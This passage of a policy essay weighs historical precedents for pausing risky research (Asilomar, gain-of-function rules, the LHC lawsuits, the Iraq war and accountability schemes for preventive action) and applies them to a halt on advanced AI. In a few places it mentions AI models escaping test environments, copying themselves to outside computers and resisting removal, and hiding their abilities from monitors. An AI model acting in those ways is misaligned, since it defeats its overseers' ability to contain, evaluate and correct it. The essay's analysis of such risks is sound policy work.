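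Scientists are divided on the new policy. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

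Officials must review the policy at least every four years, which is better than the whaling rule. Researchers and their institutions must assess each project's risks and benefits, and agencies must report every year. But the policy sets up no programme to measure the hazards, and nobody has to find out how often laboratories have accidents or whether the banned experiments have helped anyone make a vaccine. Without that information, the officials who conduct the first review may have little more evidence than those who wrote the policy.

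### Pausing an industry instead of an experiment

These cases suggest that a halt to AI should have a narrow scope, a review date and a funded team to gather the missing evidence. The body that orders the halt could copy the polyoma experiment by asking independent scientists to test a specific fear under conditions where the harm should show up easily. For example, they could give a model every opportunity to copy itself to outside computers and see whether it succeeds. The body should appoint these scientists when it orders the halt, because the companies' own staff may lack both the skills and the incentive to do the work.

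Other features of the biology cases would be hard to reproduce in AI. In 1974 a small community of academics gave up a few types of experiment for some months and could work on something else in the meantime. Gain-of-function research is an even smaller field. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) quotes an estimate that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the kind that causes concern. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, but they have invested enormous sums, and a company that stops may lose its market to one that continues.

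Neither pause needed a global body with enforcement powers. Berg's group relied on persuasion, and the US government relied on its control of research grants. Governments cannot stop AI companies by withholding grants, since private investors pay for most of the work. Even in biology, the US government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded gain-of-function research.

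Asilomar's solution also depended on containment that worked. Biologists could breed bacteria that died outside the laboratory, and they could test whether this happened. AI developers have no comparably reliable way to make a capable model harmless if it escapes, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. Until such a method exists, a body that had halted AI experiments could not safely let the most dangerous ones resume on the promise of better containment, as biologists resumed theirs after seven months.

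## The lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 a few opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) asked courts in Zurich, Cologne, Strasbourg and Honolulu to stop or restrict it because they feared it could destroy the Earth. None succeeded. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border in which physicists collide protons at almost the speed of light. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, is an intergovernmental organisation that then had 20 European member states. The biologists of 1974 had worried about epidemics and cancer, but the collider's critics claimed that an experiment might kill everyone. Their cases are therefore probably the closest courts have come to the question a tribunal for AI would face.

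### Black holes and strangelets

Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC is far too weak to make a black hole. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed it directly. A black hole that failed to evaporate might settle inside the Earth and gradually swallow it.

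The other main fear was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary matter and had a negative charge, a single strangelet could attract atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.

CERN's management commissioned a safety report from five physicists, four of whom worked there. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues argued that collisions like the LHC's had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space, often carry more energy than the LHC can produce. More than 3 × 10^22 of these higher-energy rays have hit the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times.

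This argument had a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast, so a black hole without an electric charge might pass through the Earth, while the collider's head-on collisions could make one slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. If such black holes could destroy the Earth soon enough to matter to us, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

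For strangelets, they relied on data from the RHIC, an older collider on Long Island, which suggested that the LHC would make fewer of them than the RHIC, if they exist at all. An earlier safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, had pointed out that cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years without disaster.

### Cases that ended before the physics

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the collider in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in March 2008. They relied on a U.S. law that requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action", so winning would probably have brought only a delay while officials wrote one. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), that September. She ruled that U.S. involvement was not a major federal action, because the United States had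 paid less than 10% of the construction cost and had no vote at CERN, and that the court therefore had no jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had also cited a European document on the precautionary principle, but it had never become U.S. law.

Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and did not call the fear absurd, but she wrote that policy disagreements belonged in the political process. That process was little help to people in Hawaii, because American voters could not elect anyone who had a vote on running the collider.

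Wagner appealed and lost in August 2010. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that he lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The US government did not control CERN, and CERN was not a party, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would have changed nothing. The judges also held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. This comes close to a judgement on the danger, because they required a credible threat and thought Wagner had not alleged one, but they did not examine the physics. A plaintiff who needs a hearing to show that a threat is credible may therefore never get one.

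The European cases were even shorter. Swiss courts dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland, according to the law professor Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Another group of critics applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 August 2008, according to Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights*. They argued that CERN's risk analysis had not followed standard regulations, Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reported. Three days later the court refused to order a halt, in a brief email that gave no reasons. It still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

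These rulings show how easily an international project can escape review, but they are not evidence that the collider was safe. If governments built advanced AI through a joint organisation, as the MAGIC proposal recommends, and gave that organisation CERN's immunities, people who feared its work might have no court to go to.

### How concrete a warning must be

The most useful decision for AI came from Germany. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to keep the collider's energy at levels older machines had reached. Lower courts refused to order this, and on 18 February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held her complaint inadmissible (BVerfG 2010). This too was a procedural ruling, but the judges explained what a warning of catastrophe must contain before the state has to act on it.

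They began with principles that supporters of precaution would like. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the government must protect people. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic consequences, current science and technology must practically rule them out. Where such an outcome is a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss, or at least cannot entirely exclude, the government must take suitable precautions and stop contributing to the risk.

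The complainant still had to show that a danger existed. She could not do this by demanding that the state disprove her warning (paragraph 23), or by expressing a general distrust of the laws of physics. To raise reasonable doubt, she had to address the counterarguments with sufficient expertise, and her assumptions could not contradict the field's established knowledge (paragraph 24). Some of her assumptions were unpublished, and nobody had worked them out even in outline. She also could not invent a chain of events for this one experiment that nobody could test independently, because anyone could then stop any research by inventing a disaster to fit it (paragraph 25).

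The judges added that a plaintiff must meet this minimum even when the feared harm is the destruction of the Earth (paragraph 26). They contrasted the case with earlier ones about nuclear power, in which everybody agreed that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that the plaintiff could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

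The court left the scientific controversy to the government, which had to gather information widely and consider all defensible views but did not have to follow each of them. The Appellate Body showed similar restraint in the hormones case, although there the government wanted a restriction and here it opposed one. In both cases the judges deferred to a government that had weighed respectable science, so a citizen who wants a halt has a much harder task in court than a government defending one.

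A later German ruling did address the danger. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an official statement that current science, in view of CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports, ruled out a hazard. CERN itself had requested the reports that settled the matter.

### A judge's three difficulties

Johnson asked what a judge would do if one of these cases got past the procedural obstacles. An American court can order a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. The destruction of the planet would be far worse than a delay in the laboratory's work, so the case would depend on whether the questions were serious. The judge might have to consider them at a hearing ten days after CERN received notice. The central paper on black holes was so difficult that John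 Ellis, the safety report's lead author, seemed to doubt that physicists from other fields could follow it.

A judge would normally turn to experts, but about half the world's particle physicists came to CERN for their research. Johnson writes that the experts would be afraid either for their livelihoods or for their lives. Their agreement would prove little, because the complaint was that this community had misjudged its own experiment. Johnson probably overstates the conflict of interest, since few physicists would knowingly sacrifice the Earth, and themselves with it, for a career. The more plausible worry is that they did not look hard enough for a result they didn't want.

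Balancing costs against benefits doesn't settle the question for the judge either. If the loss is infinite, the expected cost is zero when the probability is zero and infinite when it is one in a trillion, and "no risk of any significance" could fairly mean either probability. If the loss is finite, the result depends on the values chosen. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, put the chance of disaster at the RHIC at one in 10 million a year, and found that the project would have a net loss of $100 million. Johnson used a somewhat lower value for a life and somewhat higher benefits from research, and found a net gain of $1.1 billion.

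Courts have nevertheless halted dangerous work on disputed evidence. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a Kentucky railway that wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. Equal numbers of experts had testified on each side. The judges admitted that a landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but they would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". This case resembles the German nuclear ones, though, because everyone knew that landslides happen and can kill.

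When the mechanism itself is in doubt, Johnson wants judges to examine the scientists and their methods instead of the physics. They would ask how new the theory is, how many steps the safety argument has, whether the organisation tolerates dissent, and who benefits from the answer. The investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster did something like this when they blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that broke the heat shield. Johnson thought that CERN did poorly in a preliminary review, but took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. An organisation with bad habits can still be right, so judges could use this method to identify safety arguments that need another look, but not to determine which of them are wrong.

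### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into mathematics. A safety report that gives the probability of a disaster really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

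The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Suppose that a report puts the risk of disaster at one in 10^20. You think its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to about one in a million, or 100 trillion times the reported figure. A smaller figure in the report would barely change this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who also helped write the CERN report, once spoke of a probability below one in 10^40. With that figure, the total would still be about one in a million.

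A guess of one in a thousand for the chance of a flaw matches the low end of an estimate that Ord and colleagues cite: journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Arguments can fail in their theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculations. Physicists had a sound theory for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

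Experts missed a flaw in the safety case for the RHIC, which relied heavily on the argument that cosmic rays had done no harm so far. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They corrected for this and still found that the risk was tiny. Long arguments also have more places for errors. One influential analysis of strangelets at the RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

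For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument was flawed and a disaster occurred would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such confidence and wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

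The argument is weakest at that last probability because, as Ord and colleagues admit, people have very little idea what its value should be. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a trillion, the total in the first example would fall from one in a million to one in 10^15. Their formula shows that a figure like one in 10^20 is not believable, but it does not show what the right figure is.

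Several independent arguments for safety are stronger than one, because the danger is real only if all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praised the work behind CERN's black-hole analysis for providing such arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left similar ones inside the Earth, which has survived. If they are stable and uncharged, the survival of dense stars still limits how fast they could grow. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the three were fully independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They are not fully independent, however, because the same physicists made them using much of the same physics.

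### Why this does not forbid everything

Critics objected that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the Earth, and that the two imaginary risks cancel out because *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

This works for pencils but less well for colliders, where somebody has described a mechanism, however far-fetched, and anyone with some physics can describe another. The German court's minimum standard works better. It requires a warning to set out a coherent mechanism, fit what the field already knows and survive a serious attempt at refutation before the size of the harm counts. By that standard, the fact that scientists can be wrong is a good reason to check a safety report again, but it can't by itself justify a halt.

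A related objection is that halting AI gives in to what the existential-risk literature calls "Pascal's mugging", a form of fanaticism in which huge stakes outweigh tiny odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses this objection for AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer to the objection, but a high probability estimate that nobody can justify is not much better than a low one.

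### From colliders to AI

The collider cases were easy to dismiss because nearly all the relevant experts rejected the danger and cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. For AI, many researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and there is no comparable natural evidence that superintelligent machines are safe. The result of the collider cases therefore doesn't justify dismissing a suit to halt AI.

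Warnings about AI would have a decent chance of meeting the German standard. Researchers have published a mechanism, instrumental convergence, and have argued with its critics for years. Part of the mechanism is testable, and the break-ins of July 2026 partly fit it. The further step to extinction is the least testable, and a government could call it hypothetical. Even a successful plaintiff might get only "suitable precautions", such as outside testing. But the German judges would expect a state to refrain from creating such a risk itself, so a government that ran its own superintelligence project would be in a weaker position than one that only regulated companies.

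The formula also works differently for AI. It matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny. In a hypothetical case, a company puts the chance of its containment failing catastrophically at one in a million, but reviewers see a 5% chance of a flaw and a 1% chance of catastrophe if there is one. The risk is then about 0.05%, or 500 times the company's figure. Ord and colleagues point out that the formula lowers very high estimates. Allowing for errors in the argument should lower Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and raise Yann LeCun's estimate of near zero.

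In both fields, the interested party does the safety review. Ellis said in a talk that he wanted to give CERN's people "the ammunition" to convince others that the collider was safe. He also said that the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working. Johnson objected that a black hole could grow unnoticed for years, so a successful start would end the debate without showing whether the collider was safe. In the German complainant's worst case, the planet had less than five years left. The collider began high-energy collisions in 2010, so at least that version was wrong. Under the hormones ruling, a tribunal could not have used Ellis as its neutral expert on his own report.

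AI companies likewise test their own models and often choose who else may test them. Ord and colleagues recommend having a second team look for flaws in each safety assessment and other people repeat the calculations independently. CERN's report was much easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with the training could read the argument and compare it with observations of stars. Outsiders who want to check an AI company's safety argument usually need the model, the test results and the company's permission.

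## The 2003 Iraq war and the proposal for accountable preventive action

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq. Their leaders' main claim, that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, was false. They also said it might pass such weapons to terrorists. Unlike the people who feared the Large Hadron Collider, who never got a court to examine their evidence, these governments got a hearing at the United Nations Security Council. They went to war when they could not win its approval.

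The argument for invading Iraq was a version of the evidence dilemma. President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that America could not wait for final proof, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. Supporters of a halt to AI reason similarly about extinction, so they have particular reason to study what went wrong.

### Disputed intelligence and an unfinished inspection

On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441. It declared Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences", but did not expressly authorise force. Weapons inspectors returned to Iraq that month after almost four years away.

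The UN inspectors' reports were mixed. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By 14 February his teams had found no such weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions, though Iraq still could not account for many old weapons. On 7 March Blix reported better cooperation and said the remaining work would take months. The same day Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme and said documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

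Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had presented the American case to the Council on 5 February. He said solid sources supported every statement, including a claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source for the laboratories was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. Most governments on the Council had no way to question him. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

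On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a second resolution. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March. In autumn 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

Officials had also given the public a more confident account than the intelligence supported. In their classified estimate of October 2002, American agencies disagreed about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, but the public version left out much of the doubt. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the war concluded in 2016 that the intelligence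 had not established this beyond doubt.

Some of the people who were wrong about Iraq's weapons were sincere. Several governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, and Hussein's long record of obstructing inspectors gave them reason to. A procedure that detects only dishonesty would therefore have missed part of the error. A few more months of inspections might have revealed more of it, and the delay would have done little harm compared with the war.

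The people who were wrong about Iraq's weapons suffered few consequences. Bush and Blair both won re-election, and George Tenet, who had directed the CIA, received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in December 2004. The Chilcot inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion and had no power to penalise anyone. But the governments that opposed the war would not have been punished for their mistake either if Iraq had possessed the weapons.

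The consequences of the failure in Iraq may have fallen on the next government with a warning. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) judged that the failure had made international agreement on another preventive war "close to impossible". A false alarm about AI could similarly discredit a later, better-founded warning.

### A scheme to hold both sides to account

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a remedy while investigators were still searching Iraq. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) defines preventive force as military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Under the usual reading of international law, only the Security Council can authorise it. Buchanan and Keohane thought this rule was too strict, because one permanent member can veto a justified action for selfish reasons,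 and too loose, because nobody has to answer for an action that the Council approves.

Their scheme has five steps:

1. A government that wants to act preventively signs a contract with a diverse group of states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to an impartial evaluation after the action.
3. If the action goes ahead, the evaluators compare what both supporters and opponents said beforehand with what they can now establish, and ask whether the action was proportionate.
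4. Penalties follow for whichever side the evaluation goes against. A government that attacked without justification might owe compensation and lose much of its say in running the occupied country. Governments that opposed a justified action might have to help pay for reconstruction or peacekeeping.
5. If the Council blocks the action, the government can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own procedures for accountability before and after the decision.

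An accountable government must justify its decision beforehand to others who can question the evidence, and must face judgement and bear consequences afterwards, once the facts are better known. These two forms of accountability work best together, because a government that expects someone to check its statements later has a reason to make them carefully.

The penalties work rather like a warranty. A used-car seller who promises to pay for repairs loses money if the car is faulty, so buyers have more reason to believe the car is sound. Similarly, a government that will owe compensation if it exaggerates a threat is more believable when it warns of one. Buchanan later argued that powerful states would accept these constraints because they need credibility and allies, and that weaker states would join to restrain the powerful.

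If only the supporters of action were held to account, opponents could dismiss a real danger because acting was expensive or the target was a friend, and face no penalty if they were wrong. With penalties on both sides, a government has less reason to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

The scheme's penalties for inaccurate statements may also lead governments to make vague ones, since nobody can refute a warning that a threat "cannot be excluded". The rules would have to require both sides to make claims that could be proved wrong.

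### Whether a good procedure can justify the act

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, the philosopher Steven Lee (2005) argued that Buchanan and Keohane had missed a more basic question, which was how a state could be morally liable to attack for aggression that others merely expected of it. One possible answer draws on the criminal law of conspiracy, which punishes people before they carry out a crime. But Lee (2007) points out in *Preventive Intervention* that conspirators must normally have taken some step to put their intention into effect, a requirement that gives people a chance to change their minds.

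The soldiers killed in a preventive war may not even share their leaders' intentions. McMahan (2007), in *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, likewise holds that a country cannot be liable to defensive attack until its actions make it responsible for an unjust threat. Lee thinks international approval would not make such an attack right, just as a law authorising preventive detention does not make it right to lock up someone who has done nothing.

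Buchanan and Keohane replied in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), restating that they aimed to show preventive force could be justified if an appropriate institutional process led to the decision. They also wanted that process to help keep the harm proportionate when toppling a government carried considerable risks. In 2007, Buchanan developed the reply to the liability objection. He argued that if people may defend themselves against an attack due in the next moment, delay alone cannot explain why they may not prevent a later one. In his view, a state that wrongfully imposes a dire risk on others has already done wrong, although the longer delay calls for special caution.

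The reply works best when the target has done something identifiable, such as secretly building a weapon it promised not to build, and poorly when the evidence is mainly a guess about a government's intentions.

Lee's moral objection largely does not apply to a halt to AI, because a halt need not kill anyone. Governments license explosives factories without proving that the owner has wronged anyone, and they could license large training runs on the same basis. The objection applies in full if a treaty permits states to bomb data centres, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, because the people working there may have threatened nobody.

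Lee's practical objections are harder to answer. In the 2005 conference paper *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee argues that rules often succeed by drawing a bright line, such as a ban on using force first. A rule that permits force after a proper review still depends on controversial judgements that are prone to bias. Lee also feared that approved wars would serve as precedents for unapproved ones, because governments had little respect for international authority. A finding that AI has become too dangerous lacks the fairly bright line that a compute limit provides. A government could then make the same claim to hold back a rival.

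In *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, the legal philosopher Lister (2011) doubts that more discussion would correct such judgements. Lister observes that governments considering a preventive war have incentives to get the answer wrong and are unlikely to share everything they know. Groups can also reason badly together. This seems right about Iraq, where fifteen governments debated for months and still could not examine the main witness. A useful review would need the power to obtain evidence, including evidence that weakened the case for acting.

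### Iraq replayed under the scheme

In *Grasping neither war nor peace*, Banta (2018) asks whether the scheme would have made the Iraq war acceptable if the intelligence had been right. In this hypothetical, Iraq has the weapons and links to terrorists, a coalition of reasonably democratic states approves the invasion, and the United States commits to an impartial evaluation.

Most of what went wrong after the real invasion could still have happened under the proposal. Research on rebuilding states suggests that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or roughly 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people. The United States never had as many as 200,000 there, and announcing a force of 500,000 beforehand would have made the war look like a conquest. Other governments' approval of the evidence would not have prevented the looting, the sectarian militias or the decision to disband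 Iraq's army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work. Banta cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths from the war, most of them in its aftermath.

Banta also suggests that waiting would probably have led to fewer deaths, even if terrorists had eventually used Iraqi weapons against the United States and it had then fought a war of self-defence. That comparison depends heavily on the weapon, because a nuclear explosion in a large city could change the result. The argument about the aftermath doesn't depend on the comparison. If evaluators mainly ask whether the threat was real, governments have too little reason to plan for what follows an intervention.

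A halt to AI would also have an aftermath, though it would not require an occupation. Companies could stockpile chips during a six-month halt and all begin enormous training runs on the day it ended. The government proposing the halt should therefore have to submit a plan for restarting work along with its evidence of danger, and the evaluators should judge both.

### Consent in advance

Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of their own fifth step. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2011), they warned that China and Russia would probably see a coalition of democracies as a hostile military alliance. Such a coalition might provoke opposing alliances and damage cooperation on other problems, such as climate change. The objection is even stronger for AI, because a coalition of democracies would exclude China, whose laboratories are among those a global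 halt most needs to cover.

Buchanan and Keohane preferred a precommitment regime, in which a democratic government agrees in advance that countries it chooses may intervene if, for example, a violent coup removes it. The intervention would not need the Security Council's approval, but nine of the Council's fifteen members could cancel the agreement, and no permanent member could veto the cancellation. The agreement would still require independent evaluation.

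They designed this to protect weak democracies and human rights, and did not extend it to feared weapons. The basic idea still suits a halt to AI. Governments could agree now that a specified event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal, would start a three-month halt in all their countries. No government would then have to accept another's judgement about a danger it had never discussed. The trigger would need to be precise, because any government could use a vague one as an excuse to do nothing.

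Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge problems with their proposal, two of which would be worse for AI. Countries that promise to act may break the promise when the time comes. A legitimate government could also revoke its consent at will. That is reasonable for a country worried about coups, but it would let a leading AI power withdraw just as the trigger was about to apply. A minimum notice period would help, but it would not bind a country that never signed.

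### Whether anyone can penalise a powerful state

Under the 2004 scheme, a powerful country could lose the evaluation and refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest placing assets in escrow with a neutral party before the action begins. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in the 1981 agreements that ended their hostage crisis. A permanent member might also veto the evaluators' report. To prevent this, the Council could decide beforehand to treat votes on the evaluators, their findings and any penalties as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto.

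These are clever solutions for countries that have already agreed to take part, but they don't explain why a superpower would agree. According to Buchanan and Keohane, other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the 2003 war. Losing that support was already a large penalty for acting without approval, and it did not prevent the invasion.

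A deposit also has to be large enough to matter. Let B be what a government gains by exaggerating, S the deposit, and q the chance that evaluators catch the exaggeration and the government loses the money. The deposit deters a government that cares only about money when

qS > B.

As an illustration, if exaggerating is worth $20 billion to a government and the chance of losing the deposit is 25%, the deposit must exceed $80 billion to deter it. If evaluators also wrongly punish one honest warning in twenty, an honest government with $80 billion at stake faces an expected loss of $4 billion. Because a larger penalty deters honest governments as well as dishonest ones, it is better to improve the evaluators' access to evidence, which makes governments that exaggerate more likely to lose their deposits and reduces wrongful punishment.

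Penalising obstruction is harder still. In 2011 Buchanan and Keohane observed that the permanent members most likely to veto a humanitarian intervention are very powerful and unlikely to suffer severe consequences for doing so. Governments often obey rulings that hurt their interests to preserve useful agreements, so some of the critics Banta discusses go too far in thinking that the scheme would need something close to a world sovereign to bind such states. But Europe kept its hormone ban and accepted the trade sanctions, and a country that thought AI would decide its survival would tolerate much larger ones. The scheme could probably restrain ordinary exaggeration by states that want to keep cooperating, but it could not stop a great power that considered the stakes existential.

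### The scheme applied to a halt

This invented example adapts the scheme to compute. The numbers are placeholders.

1. Twenty governments, including the United States and China, sign a contract before any particular dispute arises. Each deposits $10 billion with a neutral bank, and together they appoint the evaluators.
2. On 1 March, five of them propose a six-month halt to training runs above a certain size. They submit tests in which a new model hid its abilities from its monitors, together with any results that point the other way. Scientists whom the opposing governments choose may inspect the secret material.
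3. The five governments publish their estimate of the halt's cost, a plan for restarting work and some forecasts. One forecast gives an 80% chance that an independent team will reproduce the concealment within sixty days.
4. The opponents have fourteen days to publish their own evidence and forecasts. They put the chance of reproducing the result at 30%. A government may not vote no without giving reasons.
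5. Two-thirds of the members vote for the halt. It ends after six months unless two-thirds vote to renew it, and independent teams repeat the tests in the meantime.
6. The evaluators report when the halt ends and again two years later. They exclude anyone who worked on the original tests or on the model.
7. A government on either side that hid or falsified evidence loses its deposit. The money compensates the people and companies harmed by a needless halt or, if the deception prevented a halt, the victims of any accident that followed.

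If the vote failed, the five governments could still stop training in their own countries and publish their case. They could not halt anyone else's work, so this second route would be much weaker than the one Buchanan and Keohane proposed in 2004.

Secrecy needs care in the second step. A company may have good reason to conceal a model's design, and a government may not want to reveal how a model helped someone make a weapon, but neither reason justifies keeping the evidence from every sceptic. If the case for a halt depends on a test that no opposing scientist may see, the other governments will be unable to check it, as they were unable to check Curveball's claims.

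Evaluators can use the forecasts in steps 3 and 4 to reward honesty without deciding whether AI would have killed everyone. One method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between a forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the independent team reproduces the concealment, the supporters score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the opponents score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

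A government gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting what it believes. If it privately gives the event a 30% chance but announces 80%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. If it announces 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Modest payments based on these scores would make exaggeration expensive over many forecasts. But a government might still willingly pay for one exaggerated forecast if it could stop a rival for six months.

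### Judging a disaster that never happened

A halt is easier to undo than a war, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for a short halt than for an invasion. But it is much harder to tell afterwards whether a halt was right than whether an invasion was.

After the invasion of Iraq, investigators could check the central claim by searching for the weapons, which either existed or didn't. The central claim behind a halt would be that a future model would cause a catastrophe if a company trained it. If the halt works, nobody trains the model, so no catastrophe occurs whether or not the model would have caused one.

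Suppose the halt was certain to prevent any catastrophe from the forbidden run, and evaluators start with a 10% probability that the run would have been catastrophic. A year without a catastrophe is then equally likely whether or not the run was dangerous, so it gives them no reason to change their estimate. Treating that year as proof of a false alarm would punish governments for successful halts, but governments would be rewarded even for unnecessary halts if evaluators treated it as proof of success.

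Judging by results would also be unfair to the more cautious side. Supporters of a needless halt would survive to pay compensation, but if opponents blocked a necessary halt and everyone died, nobody would be left to judge them or collect the money. A scheme meant to make both sides equally honest could therefore penalize opponents only for disasters that people survived, or for deception discovered without a disaster, and would put most of its pressure on those who gave the warning.

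*The Preventive Use of Force* contains the start of a solution. It asks evaluators to consider both the facts and whether the justification was reasonable, since a government may have good reason to believe in a weapon that turns out not to exist. For a halt, evaluators would have to rely mainly on whether the justification was reasonable. They could ask whether the tests were sound, whether the government disclosed contrary results and passed on its experts' doubts, and whether a narrower order would have dealt with the danger. All the documents would have to go into a sealed record at the time, so that nobody could rewrite the reasons later.

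Some factual questions could also be investigated later, because the model that caused the alarm would still exist. Researchers could examine it with better tools to find out whether it had concealed its abilities or the testers had misread a fault in the experiment. Evidence of a fault would count against the halt, but a government that had reported the original test honestly should not lose its deposit.

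Later success would be harder to interpret. A company might train the forbidden model without incident two years afterwards, using safeguards that researchers developed during the halt. Supporters of the halt would credit the safeguards, while opponents would conclude that the model had never been dangerous. Researchers could remove the safeguards to find out who was right, but if the original warning was correct, that experiment could cause the catastrophe. Evaluators should sometimes be free to report that they cannot tell, and to return both sides' deposits.

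## Whether the danger of extinction excuses weak accountability

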